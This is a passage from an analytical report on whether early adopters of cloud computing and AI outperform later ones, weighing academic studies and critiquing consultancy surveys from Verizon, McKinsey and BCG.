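Experience also does not spread easily within a firm. When a new department of an experienced company began using the cloud, its score was 34.3% lower than that of departments with at least three years' experience. It closed about two-thirds of the gap within a year, roughly the pace of a firm new to the cloud. A company that adopted early in one department therefore still has most of the learning to do when another department starts.

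Skill varied much more between firms than it grew with experience. A firm at the 90th percentile scored 3.5 times as high as one at the 10th, while a firm with four years' experience scored only about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high as a beginner. The better firms cut back their machines much more at weekends, when they needed fewer. On the day a machine fell idle for good, they had a 37% chance of shutting it down, compared with 18% for the others. A well-run firm that started in 2022 could easily have been using the cloud better by 2023 than a badly run firm that started in 2018.

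Compute productivity measures only how efficiently a firm uses the machines it rents, not its profit or any new product that only the cloud made possible. An early adopter might have won and kept customers with such a product, and Brand and colleagues' data would not show it.

Another British study, Romanko's *Digital opportunity* (2021), suggests that the cloud could make firms more productive, but not immediately, because they had to learn how to use it. Niebel and Schomburg summarise the pattern as a small J-curve, with an initial loss followed by a gain of about 1% for each year of use, so that a firm breaks even after two or three years. Smaller firms recovered faster.

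### Firms that moved back

Some firms have moved work from the cloud back to their own computers. McMillan and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by AFCOM, an association of data-centre managers, in which a sizeable share of businesses were moving some work back while still using the cloud for the rest. AFCOM's members run the kind of facilities that firms move back to, so they have an interest in the trend and probably hear more about it than most people.

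The best-known example is Dropbox, a file-storage company. It first kept all its data, about 500 petabytes (500 million gigabytes), on Amazon's servers and later moved it to its own. Dropbox wanted more control over quality and wanted to keep the profit that Amazon had been making.

Dropbox is an unusual cloud customer because it sells storage. A company that spends 2% of its revenue on storage has much less reason to build its own. Caldarola and Fontanelli similarly write that firms with very large computing needs may find it cheaper to own equipment than to pay a provider's profit margin. Dropbox may still have been right to start on Amazon's servers, because it could grow before it knew how much storage it would need and build its own once it did.

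In Brand and colleagues' data, less productive firms were more likely to stop using the provider. The data cover only one provider, however, so some of these firms may have switched to a competitor. None of the evidence on firms leaving shows whether early adopters were more likely to move back than late ones.

More firms are disappointed with the cloud than leave it. In one global survey that McMillan and colleagues cite, about a third of IT decision-makers said the cloud had not met their expectations, and about 80% of firms had run into unplanned costs. These firms may have been right to adopt the cloud but underestimated the work it would take.

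### When the move gets ahead of the controls

Because the cloud is easy to rent, staff can also start using it before anyone has worked out how to supervise it, which can cause worse problems than a few idle machines. In a 2022 industry survey that Brand and colleagues quote, 81% of respondents said their development teams were adopting the cloud faster than the rest of the organisation could adopt and manage it.

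Capital One, a large American bank, began moving its systems to Amazon's cloud around 2015, earlier than most of its competitors. In March 2019 a former Amazon employee used a firewall the bank had misconfigured to get credentials for its cloud storage. The intruder copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of it from credit card applications. The data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers and 80,000 bank account numbers. Capital One learned of the breach in July from an outsider's tip. Amazon said its systems had worked as designed, since customers are responsible for configuring what they build on them.

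In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, fined Capital One $80 million. The regulator found that the bank had not set up an effective way to assess the risks before moving its systems to the cloud, and that it had weaknesses in its network security, data-loss protection and handling of alerts. The bank's internal auditors missed many of the problems, and its board did not do enough to hold managers accountable for some of the problems the auditors did report.

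The order does not say that Capital One rushed to get ahead of other banks. Waiting would not necessarily have prevented the breach, since firms that adopted the cloud much later have also left data exposed through configuration mistakes. Assessing the risks before the move might have prevented it, and the bank could have done that in 2015.

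## Are early adopters of AI winning so far?

Firms have used two kinds of AI. Until 2022 most of it was predictive AI, which forecasts things such as when a machine will need repair. Generative AI, which produces text, images and code, spread quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and today's agents grew out of it. Only predictive AI has been in use long enough for researchers to follow its early adopters for several years.

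### Factories that used AI by 2017

*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census Bureau data on manufacturers. A 2021 survey of about 28,500 plants recorded whether they relied on AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. A second dataset covered about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2021 and recorded how much AI each one used in 2017. Even in 2021, only 23% of plants used any AI.

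The researchers combined the answers into a score for AI use and estimated how results differed when the score was one standard deviation higher. Plants with the higher score produced about 10% more value, but they were also bigger. After the researchers allowed for size and industry, the gap almost disappeared. After they also allowed for age, management, equipment and several other factors, plants with the higher score were 1.33% less productive.

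The true loss could be larger than 1.33% if well-run plants were more likely to adopt AI and the data did not fully capture how well they were run. The researchers therefore looked for something that made a plant more likely to use AI but was otherwise unrelated to its productivity, and chose whether its manager had named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers had not named it used 0.08 of a standard deviation more AI and produced about 6% less per worker. If AI caused that whole gap, using a full standard deviation more AI would do about twelve times as much harm. After accounting for equipment, the method gives a productivity loss of 44% for that increase.

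That figure describes only about 3% of plants, those that adopted AI because they happened to have the expertise, and its plausible range runs from about 13% to 65%. Managers who had never thought about AI would also not have named expertise as an obstacle, so some of the 6% gap could come from inattentive management. McElheran and colleagues reasonably reply that the manager's answer made no difference to AI use in workshops that make one-off products or in firms with a single plant, and that it made no measurable difference to productivity there either.

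A simpler comparison of each firm in 2012 with itself in 2017 gives a loss of about 2%. All three methods give an initial loss, so there probably was one, but for most adopters it was probably much closer to 2% than to 44%.

Older plants lost the most. In the estimates that rely on expertise, only plants at least 25 years old had a measurable loss. After adopting AI, older plants tended to give up methods that had worked, and fewer of their shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' loss to this, though the April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* put the share at about a third. Plants also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. The dip was therefore a real loss from reorganising and not just work missing from the accounts, which was how Brynjolfsson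 and colleagues first explained the J-curve.

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster between 2017 and 2021. Their employment grew by 0.8% more, while manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. Their sales grew by about 0.5% more and their sales per worker by about 0.3% more.

Both the loss and the recovery depended on a firm's age. Applying the study's estimates to firms of three ages gives these figures for one standard deviation more AI:

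| Age of firm | Effect on productivity, 2012–17 | Extra growth in sales per worker, 2017–21 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| 50 years | −4.1% | 0.0% |

The two columns measure productivity differently, so their sum is only a rough guide. A 25-year-old firm, about the average age in the data, seems to have regained only a small part of its loss by 2021. A 50-year-old firm had regained nothing, while firms younger than about 13 years had no loss to recover from. McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains would exceed the losses.

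The growth figures also include only firms that survived until 2021. If AI had caused one extra firm in 200 to close, the lost sales would have cancelled out about all of the 0.5% gain among the survivors. AI may instead have helped firms survive, in which case the figures are too low. But the firms that the initial dip hurt most are the most likely to be missing, and McElheran and colleagues think their longer-term estimates are probably too favourable.

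AI probably paid off early for young manufacturers, but whether it did for older ones is unproven. Most of the firms in the comparison group probably still had no AI in 2021, so the study is evidence about adopting early rather than not at all. It does not show how a firm that started in 2021 would have done by 2025.

### Large companies and banks

In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the annual reports of 510 large US companies to the securities regulator from 2016 to 2025. A score of 1 meant no sign that the company used AI, 3 meant it used AI in particular products or processes, and 5 meant it used AI throughout the business. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4. Two-thirds of these companies were technology companies.

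Profit margins followed a J-curve. They were 1 to 3 percentage points lower when companies were exploring or piloting AI than when they had none, and about 6 points higher when AI was deeply embedded. The 6-point difference is about half the average margin of 12%.

The evidence for the dip is weaker than the evidence for the gain from deep use. Technology companies showed no dip. Other companies did, but it was no longer statistically significant when Yu and colleagues compared them with companies in the same sector and year. The gain from deep use held up in that comparison, at about 3 points for technology companies and 15 for the rest. The 15-point estimate is hard to trust because only 19 companies outside technology had reached deep use.

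Revenue per employee did not rise with deep use, and it was 4% to 5% lower among companies that were exploring or piloting AI. If AI had made these companies more productive, their revenue per employee would probably have shown some sign of it. Any link between AI use and profit could also arise because profitable companies can afford to invest more in AI. Yu and colleagues say their results are correlations.

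The scores also mix companies that use AI with companies that sell it. The chip makers AMD and Broadcom both scored 5, but AMD's profits depend far more on other firms' demand for AI chips than on its own use of AI. The study also partly selects companies that went on to do well. For example, it includes Airbnb's results from 2020, although Airbnb joined the index only in 2023.

Most importantly, the scores measure how deeply a company uses AI, not how early it started. The restaurant chain Chipotle scored 4 in 2018 and 1 from 2020 to 2024, so it adopted AI early and then stopped using it, or at least stopped writing about it. A company that began in 2023 and scored 5 two years later would count among the successes.

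Investors' reactions are no better evidence now than they were in the dot-com years. Yu and colleagues mention Allbirds, a shoe company whose share price rose more than 600% after it announced that it would become NewBird AI.

Early results for banks adopting generative AI are the opposite of the pattern that cash machines produced. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, estimated that American banks' return on equity, meaning profit as a percentage of shareholders' money, fell by 4.28 percentage points after they adopted the technology, compared with an average return of about 10.8%. The fall was 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones.

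Kikuchi estimated that return on assets fell by 0.46 percentage points at banks that adopted AI. For the median bank in the data, with assets of $5.8 billion, that is about $27 million a year, far more than most firms spend on AI. AI adoption probably did not cause this loss. Kikuchi counted a bank as an adopter if its filings contained any of a list of terms, which included "digital transformation" as well as "ChatGPT". The main sample had only 126 banks, 41 of them adopters. Kikuchi also dated the start of adoption to the first quarter of 2023, when rising interest rates were hurting many regional banks and Silicon Valley Bank failed.

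In a different model from the same paper, adopting banks were more profitable than others, which Kikuchi attributes to better banks adopting first. One could reasonably conclude that generative AI had not visibly raised banks' profits by 2025, but not that it had cut them by more than a third.

### Which firms bought generative AI first

OpenAI's customer records provide better evidence on who adopts first. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) matched buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, with the financial accounts of US public companies. The buyers signed up between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

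| Median public company, 2024 | Bought ChatGPT Enterprise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development spending | $113 million | $10 million |

The buyers also had higher revenue per employee before they signed up, even after Chatterji and colleagues adjusted for industry and number of staff. Firms that had invested heavily in research, software and the running of the organisation by 2021 were more likely to buy. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so it cannot have caused those investments.

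This is an unusually clear case of the selection effect, and Chatterji and colleagues do not measure whether the product improved results. Some of the companies without an account must also use a competitor's AI, so the comparison does not separate AI users from non-users.

### How much firms have gained so far

Estimates of how many firms have adopted AI depend on the survey question, so a firm that starts today is early by one estimate and late by another. In late April 2026, 19.8% of US businesses told the Census Bureau they had used AI in some part of their work in the previous two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of nearly 6,000 senior executives surveyed in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 said their firms used AI.

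Very few of these firms had seen results from AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% of executives said AI had not affected their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25%.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 finance executives, mostly in the last weeks of 2025, about how AI had affected their firms that year. Their answers about revenue and staff numbers imply that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.6%. But when the executives estimated the productivity gain directly, they put it at 1.8% on average, according to the *AI Survey Appendix*, and they expected 3.0% in 2026.

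Baslandze and colleagues think the revenue will probably come later. Employees may already be working faster or producing better work that customers have yet to pay for. This is plausible and fits the J-curve, but executives who have bought a new technology may also overestimate what it does. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but revenue data from 2027 and 2028 could.

Most firms had not spent much on AI. The median firm in the survey planned to spend $35,000 on it in 2026. Among firms with at least 500 employees, the median was $300,000, or $258 per employee. Spending on that scale is unlikely to have raised or lowered a large company's profits by now.

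An average can hide large gains at a few firms. Both surveys also cover all firms rather than comparing early adopters with late ones. Still, if nine in ten executives see no effect on productivity, few early adopters can have built a lead that competitors would struggle to close.

### Does fast progress favour waiting?

AI is improving much faster than cash machines or ERP software did, which affects the case for adopting early in two opposite ways.

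The argument for waiting is that latecomers will be able to buy something better. A factory that installed machine vision in 2017 had to train the system on its own pictures of good and faulty products. Later buyers of generative AI could subscribe to a system that could already do many tasks. A firm that builds its procedures around today's agents may have to redo those procedures in a year or two, much as some early ERP adopters had to install their systems twice.

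Renting reduces this problem, as it did with the cloud, because subscribers get each improved model when the vendor releases it. Baslandze and colleagues found that subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of small firms' AI spending and 54% of large firms'. Use of ChatGPT Enterprise accelerated among all customers at about the same time in early 2026, whenever they had joined. Chatterji and colleagues think this reflects changes that affected every customer.

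The argument for moving early is that a firm can rent an AI model but has to build an organisation that knows how to use it. In MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, Kristina McElheran said that firms that had already gone through a digital transformation "have a much easier ride". If that is right, each improvement in AI is worth more to a firm that has already reorganised, and faster progress would widen its lead.

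In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) used US job advertisements to study whether firms that had taken up remote work were quicker to take up generative AI. To avoid comparing good firms with bad ones, Schubert looked at firms that had to offer remote work because other employers in their labour markets did. Firms whose share of remote job advertisements was 10 percentage points higher in 2021 and 2022 had a share mentioning generative AI about 0.4 points higher in 2023 and 2024. These firms had hired more people with technical and managerial skills, which seems to have helped them adopt generative AI.

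Schubert measures whether firms adopted AI, not whether they profited from it. Remote work, rather than an early version of AI, prepared those firms to adopt it, so a firm can become at least partly ready for AI without buying any. McElheran's comment supports this, because the firms that had an easier time had organized their data beforehand.

An example with invented figures shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose a firm must spend $2 million once to reorganise, which takes a year, and $3 million to connect each new AI system to its other software. Today's system would then earn it $1 million a year, while a better one, due in year 3, would earn $4 million.

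| Net gain, $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys now, replaces the system in year 3 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reorganises in year 2, buys in year 3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Does nothing until year 3 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The firm that buys now does better than the firm that does nothing, as advocates of early adoption would predict, but worse than the firm that reorganises first and buys later. This is because it pays $3 million to connect a system that earns it only $1 million before it needs replacing. Buying now would be the best choice if today's system earned more than $3 million a year, or if connecting each system cost less than $1 million. Connection may well cost that little for a simple subscription, but it probably doesn't for an agent with access to a firm's accounts, customer records and payments.

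The example assumes that the firm knows how to reorganise before it has used AI, which is doubtful. The firm can learn how from a small trial. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) includes this learning in a mathematical model in which a firm can wait, run a pilot or deploy AI fully. In the model, faster progress makes AI more valuable but also gives firms more reason to delay commitments they can't reverse. A firm needs a stronger case for skipping the pilot and deploying fully when it can learn more from a pilot or expects future AI to be better. The case for delay is weaker when systems let a firm swap one AI model for another. The paper contains no data on firms, so it supports the strategy in theory but doesn't show that it has worked in practice.

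None of these results shows how early adopters of agents will fare. Chatterji and colleagues report that almost all the output they measured up to March 2026 came from ChatGPT and other non-agent tools. The surveys of executives ended in January 2026, and the factory data cover AI from before ChatGPT. McElheran and colleagues needed four years of results after 2017 to find any recovery. If agents take as long, the first useful comparison of firms that deployed them in 2026 with firms that waited will be possible in about 2030.

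## What do consultancies say about moving early, and do their figures show it?

Consultancies and technology suppliers have advised firms on timing without waiting for such a comparison. In September 2025 Apotheker and colleagues at BCG wrote that AI was advancing fast, "making catching up more difficult with each passing week". In a press release, BCG told the 60% of firms with little to show for their AI spending to "move fast or risk being left in the wake". This is the urgency narrative, the message that a firm must adopt now or fall permanently behind.

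The claim that early adopters win is older than generative AI. Three publications offer figures for it: a 2014 survey that the telephone company Verizon sponsored, a 2018 simulation by McKinsey's research arm, and a 2025 report by BCG. Judging each one requires knowing which firms the researchers studied, how they picked the leaders, what they measured, what they concluded and who paid for the work.

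### A survey of attitudes

Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *The Digital Dividend* (2014) surveyed 672 managers at organisations with more than 500 employees, or more than 1,000 in the United States. Of these, 509 belonged to the magazine's own Advisory Council. Only 9% worked in IT.

Survey respondents chose which of three descriptions best matched their organisation's attitude to new technology. "Pioneers" strongly believed in its benefits and sought a first-mover advantage. "Followers" watched the leaders and invested once the benefits were proven. "Cautious" firms waited until a technology was well established.

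| | Pioneers | Followers | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 34% | 35% | 30% |
| Reported growth above 30% | 20% | 10% | under 7% |
| Said they were ahead of competitors | 64% | 56% | 39% |

The survey classifies firms by their attitude to new technology rather than by when they adopted it, so a firm whose managers were keen but bought late would count as a Pioneer. Some Pioneers also waited for proven benefits, which is how the survey defines a Follower. Among firms that did not use advanced analytics, Pioneers were much more likely than the others to say this was because it had no proven return or did not suit their customers.

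The growth figures have other possible explanations. According to Verizon's *Decisive New Technology Adoption Leads to Competitive Advantage*, 62% of technology firms, which made up 16% of the sample, were Pioneers, compared with 18% of public-sector organisations. Firms in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa were also more likely to be Pioneers. If, for example, 25% of technology firms and 5% of all other organisations grew by more than 30%, regardless of their attitudes, about 11% of Pioneers and 7% of the rest would have grown that fast, because more of the Pioneers were technology firms. The mix of industries could account for part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Growth may also affect how managers answer, since a manager whose firm is growing by 30% a year is more likely to describe it as bold.

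Harvard Business Review Analytic Services described the link as a correlation, but also wrote that decisive adoption "leads to competitive advantage". Verizon's press release went further, announcing that early adoption leads to better business outcomes and that Pioneers had more than twice the growth of Followers. The survey found only that twice as many Pioneers as Followers were growing very fast, which doesn't mean their average growth was twice as high. For example, if 20 of 100 Pioneers grew by 35% and the rest by 5%, their average growth would be 11%. If 10 of 100 Followers grew by 35% and the rest by 5%, theirs would be 8%.

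The trade press repeated the stronger claim, that early adoption caused growth. Insurance & Technology's *Tech Pioneers Gain the First-Mover Advantage* reported that the fastest Pioneers had grown "as a result of early tech adoption". It also quoted a Verizon manager saying that insurers that had not planned ahead were realising "they're out of time". An InvestSMART article (2014) concluded that the numbers "debunk" the old view that adopting early is too risky.

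The original report said that the advantage could be fleeting, because other companies catch up and may avoid the problems that the Pioneers faced. Verizon's press release left this out. Verizon's marketing chief wrote on the report's sponsor page that Cautious companies were likely to stay behind, but also that it was not too late to become a Pioneer. Both claims served Verizon's commercial interests, since it sold mobile, cloud and machine-to-machine services, all of which the survey asked about.

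### A simulation of 2030

The full simulation by the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, appears in *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the institute's researchers wrote without charge for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. They sorted firms into three groups by how quickly each would adopt a broad set of AI technologies throughout its business, then calculated how each group's cash flow would change by 2030, after subtracting the costs of investing in AI and of the transition.

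| Group | Uses AI throughout the business | Share of firms | Change in cash flow by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-runners | within five to seven years | about 10% | +122% |
| Followers | by 2030 | 20–30% | +10% |
| Laggards | not by 2030 | 60–70% | −23% |

No firm had done any of this in 2018. The simulation's evidence about firms came mainly from two 2017 surveys, one of about 1,600 executives and one of more than 3,000 companies in ten countries. The researchers first estimated how a firm's chance of adopting AI depended on its rivals' adoption, its existing digital technology, the other AI tools it used and the profit it expected. They then estimated how much adoption added to profit growth. Early adopters came out 15% to 20% ahead of the average, but this estimate used the growth that executives expected over the next three years. The researchers then projected adoption year by year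 to 2030, assuming that these relationships stayed the same.

Two assumptions produce most of the gap between the groups. The first concerns starting strength. The researchers assumed that front-runners' growth from AI would resemble that of the top quarter of high-growth firms, so front-runners' fast growth is an input to the model rather than a finding. They also describe front-runners as firms that tend to start with strong digital systems and a greater willingness to invest, which builds the selection effect into the model.

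The simulation's other assumption is that front-runners take market share from laggards, while laggards keep the same costs and sources of revenue as today. The 23% loss therefore applies to a firm that loses customers for more than a decade and doesn't respond. The researchers also assumed that rivals' adoption would keep pushing firms to adopt as strongly as it did in 2017. They acknowledge that this pressure may fade as the value of moving first disappears, so their adoption forecast may be an upper bound.

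By a rough calculation from these figures, most of what front-runners gain comes from other firms. If 100 firms each start with a cash flow of $100, the 10 front-runners gain $1,220 in total and the 25 followers gain $250, while the 65 laggards lose $1,495, so their combined cash flow hardly changes. Real front-runners are probably larger than average, so the true balance would differ.

The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers grouped the firms. If they had put the five most advanced followers in the top group, and each of those firms had gained 10%, the front-runners' average gain would drop from 122% to about 85%, even though no firm's own gain had changed. The researchers say in a footnote that their grouping is "arbitrary" and that a different one would only redistribute the gains and losses.

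The simulated 23% loss falls on firms that adopt AI but stop halfway, as well as on those that never adopt it, though it is often read as the result of not adopting AI at all. In the simulation, about 70% of companies have adopted at least one kind of AI by 2030, yet 60% to 70% are classed as laggards. Roughly half of the laggards must therefore be using AI, just not throughout the business.

In the simulation, followers end up with 10% more cash flow than they have today. They finish far behind the front-runners, but a firm that waits and then adopts thoroughly still gains. McKinsey Global Institute's own summary, *Notes from the AI frontier*, describes only the two extremes, not the followers. It says late adopters may struggle because front-runners have already captured the opportunities. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the simulation assumes it and so can't test it.

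The institute's researchers, writing in MIT Sloan Management Review, gave cash machines as an example of a technology that was less risky to adopt late because competition around them was weak. The studies of American and Spanish banks suggest otherwise.

### Has the forecast come true?

The researchers say their numbers are meant to show directions and are not forecasts, but some of what they simulated can now be compared with surveys.

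| | 2017 | Simulated for 2030 | Recent surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use at least some AI | 33% | 70% | 19.8% of US businesses in April 2026; 69% of executives in four countries in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Use AI throughout the business | 3% | 35% | 5% "future-built" in BCG's 2025 survey |

Whether firms have adopted AI faster or more slowly than expected depends on the survey used. The simulated shares weight firms by their share of economic activity, so large companies count for more. The 69% is therefore a better match than the US figure, which includes many small businesses. The starting point of 33% was probably too high. The researchers warned that their data might be skewed towards early adopters, and only 23% of the American factories that McElheran and colleagues studied were using any AI in 2021.

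Firms have been much slower to use AI throughout the business than to start using it. BCG's category differs from the institute's, but if the two are roughly comparable, the share of firms using AI throughout the business rose from 3% to 5% in eight years. It would have to rise by another 30 percentage points by 2030.

The front-runners should have finished adopting by about 2025. In the simulation, they spend more cash than they bring in for the first few years, and their gains accelerate after about five. Some gains should have shown by now, but nine in ten executives surveyed last winter saw no effect of AI on their firm's sales per employee. This doesn't refute the simulation, since the institute said that the effects would build slowly and that a slow start would be no reason to dismiss AI. Today's generative AI and agents also differ from the tools the executives of 2017 had in mind.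 But no one has yet observed the simulated gap of 122% against minus 23%.

### A score that includes results

BCG's 2025 report is the strongest of the three in one respect, because it takes its financial figures from company databases rather than from managers' assessments of their own firms. Apotheker and colleagues surveyed 1,250 executives who make decisions about AI, about 90% of them at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion.

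Each executive rated their company on 41 capabilities, choosing one of four stages for each. BCG combined the weighted ratings into a score from 0 to 100. It called the 5% of companies that scored above 75, roughly 60 firms, "future-built". Those between 50 and 75 were "scaling", and the 60% with 50 or less were "laggards".

The 41 items include outcomes in customer experience and operations, so BCG chose its leaders partly for their results. It also defines the lowest group as firms that are not generating value. Its finding that the future-built get more value from AI is therefore partly true by definition. The ratings may also be connected because an executive whose company is doing well is likely to think well of its strategy, data and staff. BCG acknowledges that the answers may suffer from perception bias and describe only the part of the business the executive knows best.

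The financial comparison is between future-built companies and laggards, and leaves out the 35% in between. Future-built companies had 1.6 times the operating profit margin of the laggards, 2.7 times the return on invested capital and 3.6 times the total shareholder return (the gain from dividends and a rising share price). BCG doesn't give the underlying returns, so a multiple of 3.6 could mean 36% against 10%, or 3.6% against 1%.

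The shareholder return covers June 2022 to May 2025, a period that began five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and was mostly over before companies paid much attention to agents. BCG measured the companies' AI capabilities in 2025, after investors had earned most or all of the return. BCG says that future-built companies put predictive AI on the chief executive's agenda as early as 2021, and that earlier work may have raised their share prices. It is just as possible that companies with rising share prices and high profits had more money to spend on AI.

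Industry could also explain much of the difference. Software, telecommunications and payments companies scored highest for AI, while fashion, chemicals and construction scored lowest. June 2022 was close to a low point for technology shares, which then recovered strongly. BCG does not say that it compared companies within the same industry. Future-built companies also had 3.5 times as many patents as laggards, which suggests that many of them were already more inventive than most. BCG itself says that a company's performance has many causes besides AI.

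BCG could run a better test fairly easily. It ran a similar survey in 2024, so it could check whether shares in the companies that scored highest then went on to beat those of similar companies in the same industry.

### Is the gap widening?

BCG asked executives how much AI had changed revenue and costs in the areas where their firms used it, and what they expected by 2028. The table gives the answers as percentages of annual revenue.

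| | Laggards | Future-built | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue increase, 2024 | 1.2% | 6.2% | 5.0 |
| Revenue increase expected, 2028 | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4 |
| Cost reduction, 2024 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 4.0 |
| Cost reduction expected, 2028 | 9.6% | 13.6% | 4.0 |

The gap in revenue is expected to widen and the gap in costs to stay the same, but as a multiple, the future-built firms' lead shrinks in both. In 2024 they gained about five times as much revenue from AI as the laggards, and their forecast for 2028 is twice the laggards' forecast. The laggards expect to gain more by 2028 than the future-built firms had gained in 2024, so by their own forecasts they are less than four years behind.

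Executives may be too optimistic about AI, and those with the least experience of it may be the most optimistic. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of respondents who had expected AI to cut their workforce over the past year was about double the share who reported that it had. BCG's case that the gap will keep widening rests partly on the same kind of forecast.

BCG's surveys also show many firms moving up. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of laggards fell from 74% to 60%, and the share of scaling firms rose from 22% to 35%. Apotheker and colleagues add that the methods of future-built firms are clearly set out and "available to all". If so, it is unclear why catching up should get harder every week.

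### BCG's surveys in 2026

BCG's *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (January 2026) reports a survey of 2,360 executives, 640 of them CEOs. BCG sorted the CEOs into three types using a statistical method that groups similar answers. About 15% were "Trailblazers", who stood out for the share of their transformation budget that went to AI, the share of their staff they had trained, the hours they spent learning about AI, their excitement, and their confidence that AI would pay off.

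None of these five things is a result. Trailblazers put 73% of their transformation budgets into AI and the other two groups about a quarter, but that measures spending, not earnings. As evidence that Trailblazers see significant returns, BCG gives two examples from its own clients. The electronics manufacturer Foxconn had identified a target of more than $400 million in savings. The consumer goods company Reckitt had doubled its "quality output" in marketing and cut some routine work by up to 90%. Spending is a particularly poor sign of success here, since 94% of the organisations surveyed would go on investing even if AI did not pay off within a year.

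A second survey, *CEOs Are Starting to See Value from AI. Now Comes Execution* (Seppä, Berthion and colleagues, 2026), asked 152 CEOs directly about results. It defined high performers as companies that reported cutting costs by at least 10%, or raising revenue by at least 5%, through AI. Low performers reported cost cuts of less than 5% or revenue growth of less than 2%. The survey left out the companies in between to make the contrast clearer, which also makes the difference look larger.

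| Share of CEOs | High performers | Low performers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed who is accountable for results | 46% | 24% |
| Fully fund people and change | 44% | 24% |
| Define the profit effect of every AI project | 25% | 5% |
| Reshape the business around AI | 14% | 2% |

Seppä and colleagues say that high performers are about seven times as likely to redesign their work from end to end (14% against 2%). The low group had at most 152 CEOs, so 2% of it is at most three, and one or two different answers would change the multiple a great deal. The 14% also means that 86% of the companies with the largest reported gains had not reshaped their business around AI.

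Cause and effect are uncertain in the other rows as well. A company that defines the profit effect of every project can report a gain, while one that doesn't may have a similar gain and not know it. Still, the survey is useful because none of the four practices concerns when a company started using AI.

### What consultancies earn from AI

Consultancies have a large financial interest in firms adopting AI soon. BCG (2026) reported that its revenue rose from $13.5 billion in 2024 to $14.4 billion in 2025, with more than 40% coming from services focused on AI and technology. According to Bloomberg's *Boston Consulting Group Says AI Work Brought 25% of 2025 Revenue* (2026), AI services alone made up 25%, which works out to about $3.6 billion.

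BCG also said its AI services grew by 25% in 2025. If the two figures describe the same services, AI accounted for about $0.7 billion of BCG's $0.9 billion revenue growth, and the rest of the firm grew by less than 2%. In an interview published by BCG, its chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, described a near "infinite need" among companies for help with AI.

Its competitors have made similar bets. Bain & Company says work involving AI and technology makes up about 30% of its consulting business and expects that share to reach 50%, the Miami Herald reported. Some consultancies also have ties to companies that sell AI. BCG announced a multiyear expansion of its partnership with OpenAI in February 2026, and McKinsey has set up a joint group with Google Cloud.

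Consultancies' commercial interest probably affects which studies they do, since they have little reason to look for firms that waited, bought a better system later and did well. That interest doesn't make their claims false, and people who sell a service often know a lot about it.

### The case for listening to them

Consultancies work inside many companies at once, so they can see things that academic researchers can't, such as projects that never appear in an annual report, including those that clients abandon. BCG seems to draw on that experience in explaining why laggards fail. It says that senior managers hand AI to people further down who are unsure what to do with it, and that companies scatter their effort over dozens of small projects. But outsiders can't check this kind of evidence, and it comes from companies that chose to hire a consultancy, which may differ from those that didn't.

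The way consultancies charge may also limit exaggeration. On BCG's biggest AI projects, more of its fee now depends on the client reaching goals such as lower costs, so it would lose money by pushing clients into hopeless projects. That is a good reason to trust its view of which projects will work, but a weaker reason to trust its view of timing, because a client that waits pays no fee.

BCG has also published findings that do not serve its interests. Levin, Tretiakov and Wagner conceded that the earliest adopters of AI often earned a negative return. Seppä and colleagues tell CEOs that AI rarely breaks even within 12 months.

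Perhaps the best defence of these reports is that their practical advice is mostly about reorganising. Apotheker and colleagues recommend that a company put 70% of its effort into people and processes, 20% into technology and 10% into algorithms. They say that agents should be the next step for a company that already uses AI well, not the starting point, and that companies typically fail when they try to reinvent themselves without first building the necessary skills and systems. They are also concerned that 72% of companies report unmanaged AI security risks. A company that followed this advice would move more carefully than one that had read only the final page, where they say that time is short.

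The 70% is a rule of thumb, however, and its meaning has shifted. In 2025 it described where a company should direct its effort. A year later Seppä and colleagues wrote that 70% of the value of AI comes from changes in how a company works, citing BCG's experience.

Academic research on ERP, the internet and the cloud supports the general idea that firms gain most when they also change how they work. But BCG's report, which advises firms to "move now", breaks its results down by industry and region, not by company age. Age made a large difference among American manufacturers, with older firms faring worse than young ones.

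## Why do firms act on warnings that they will be left behind?

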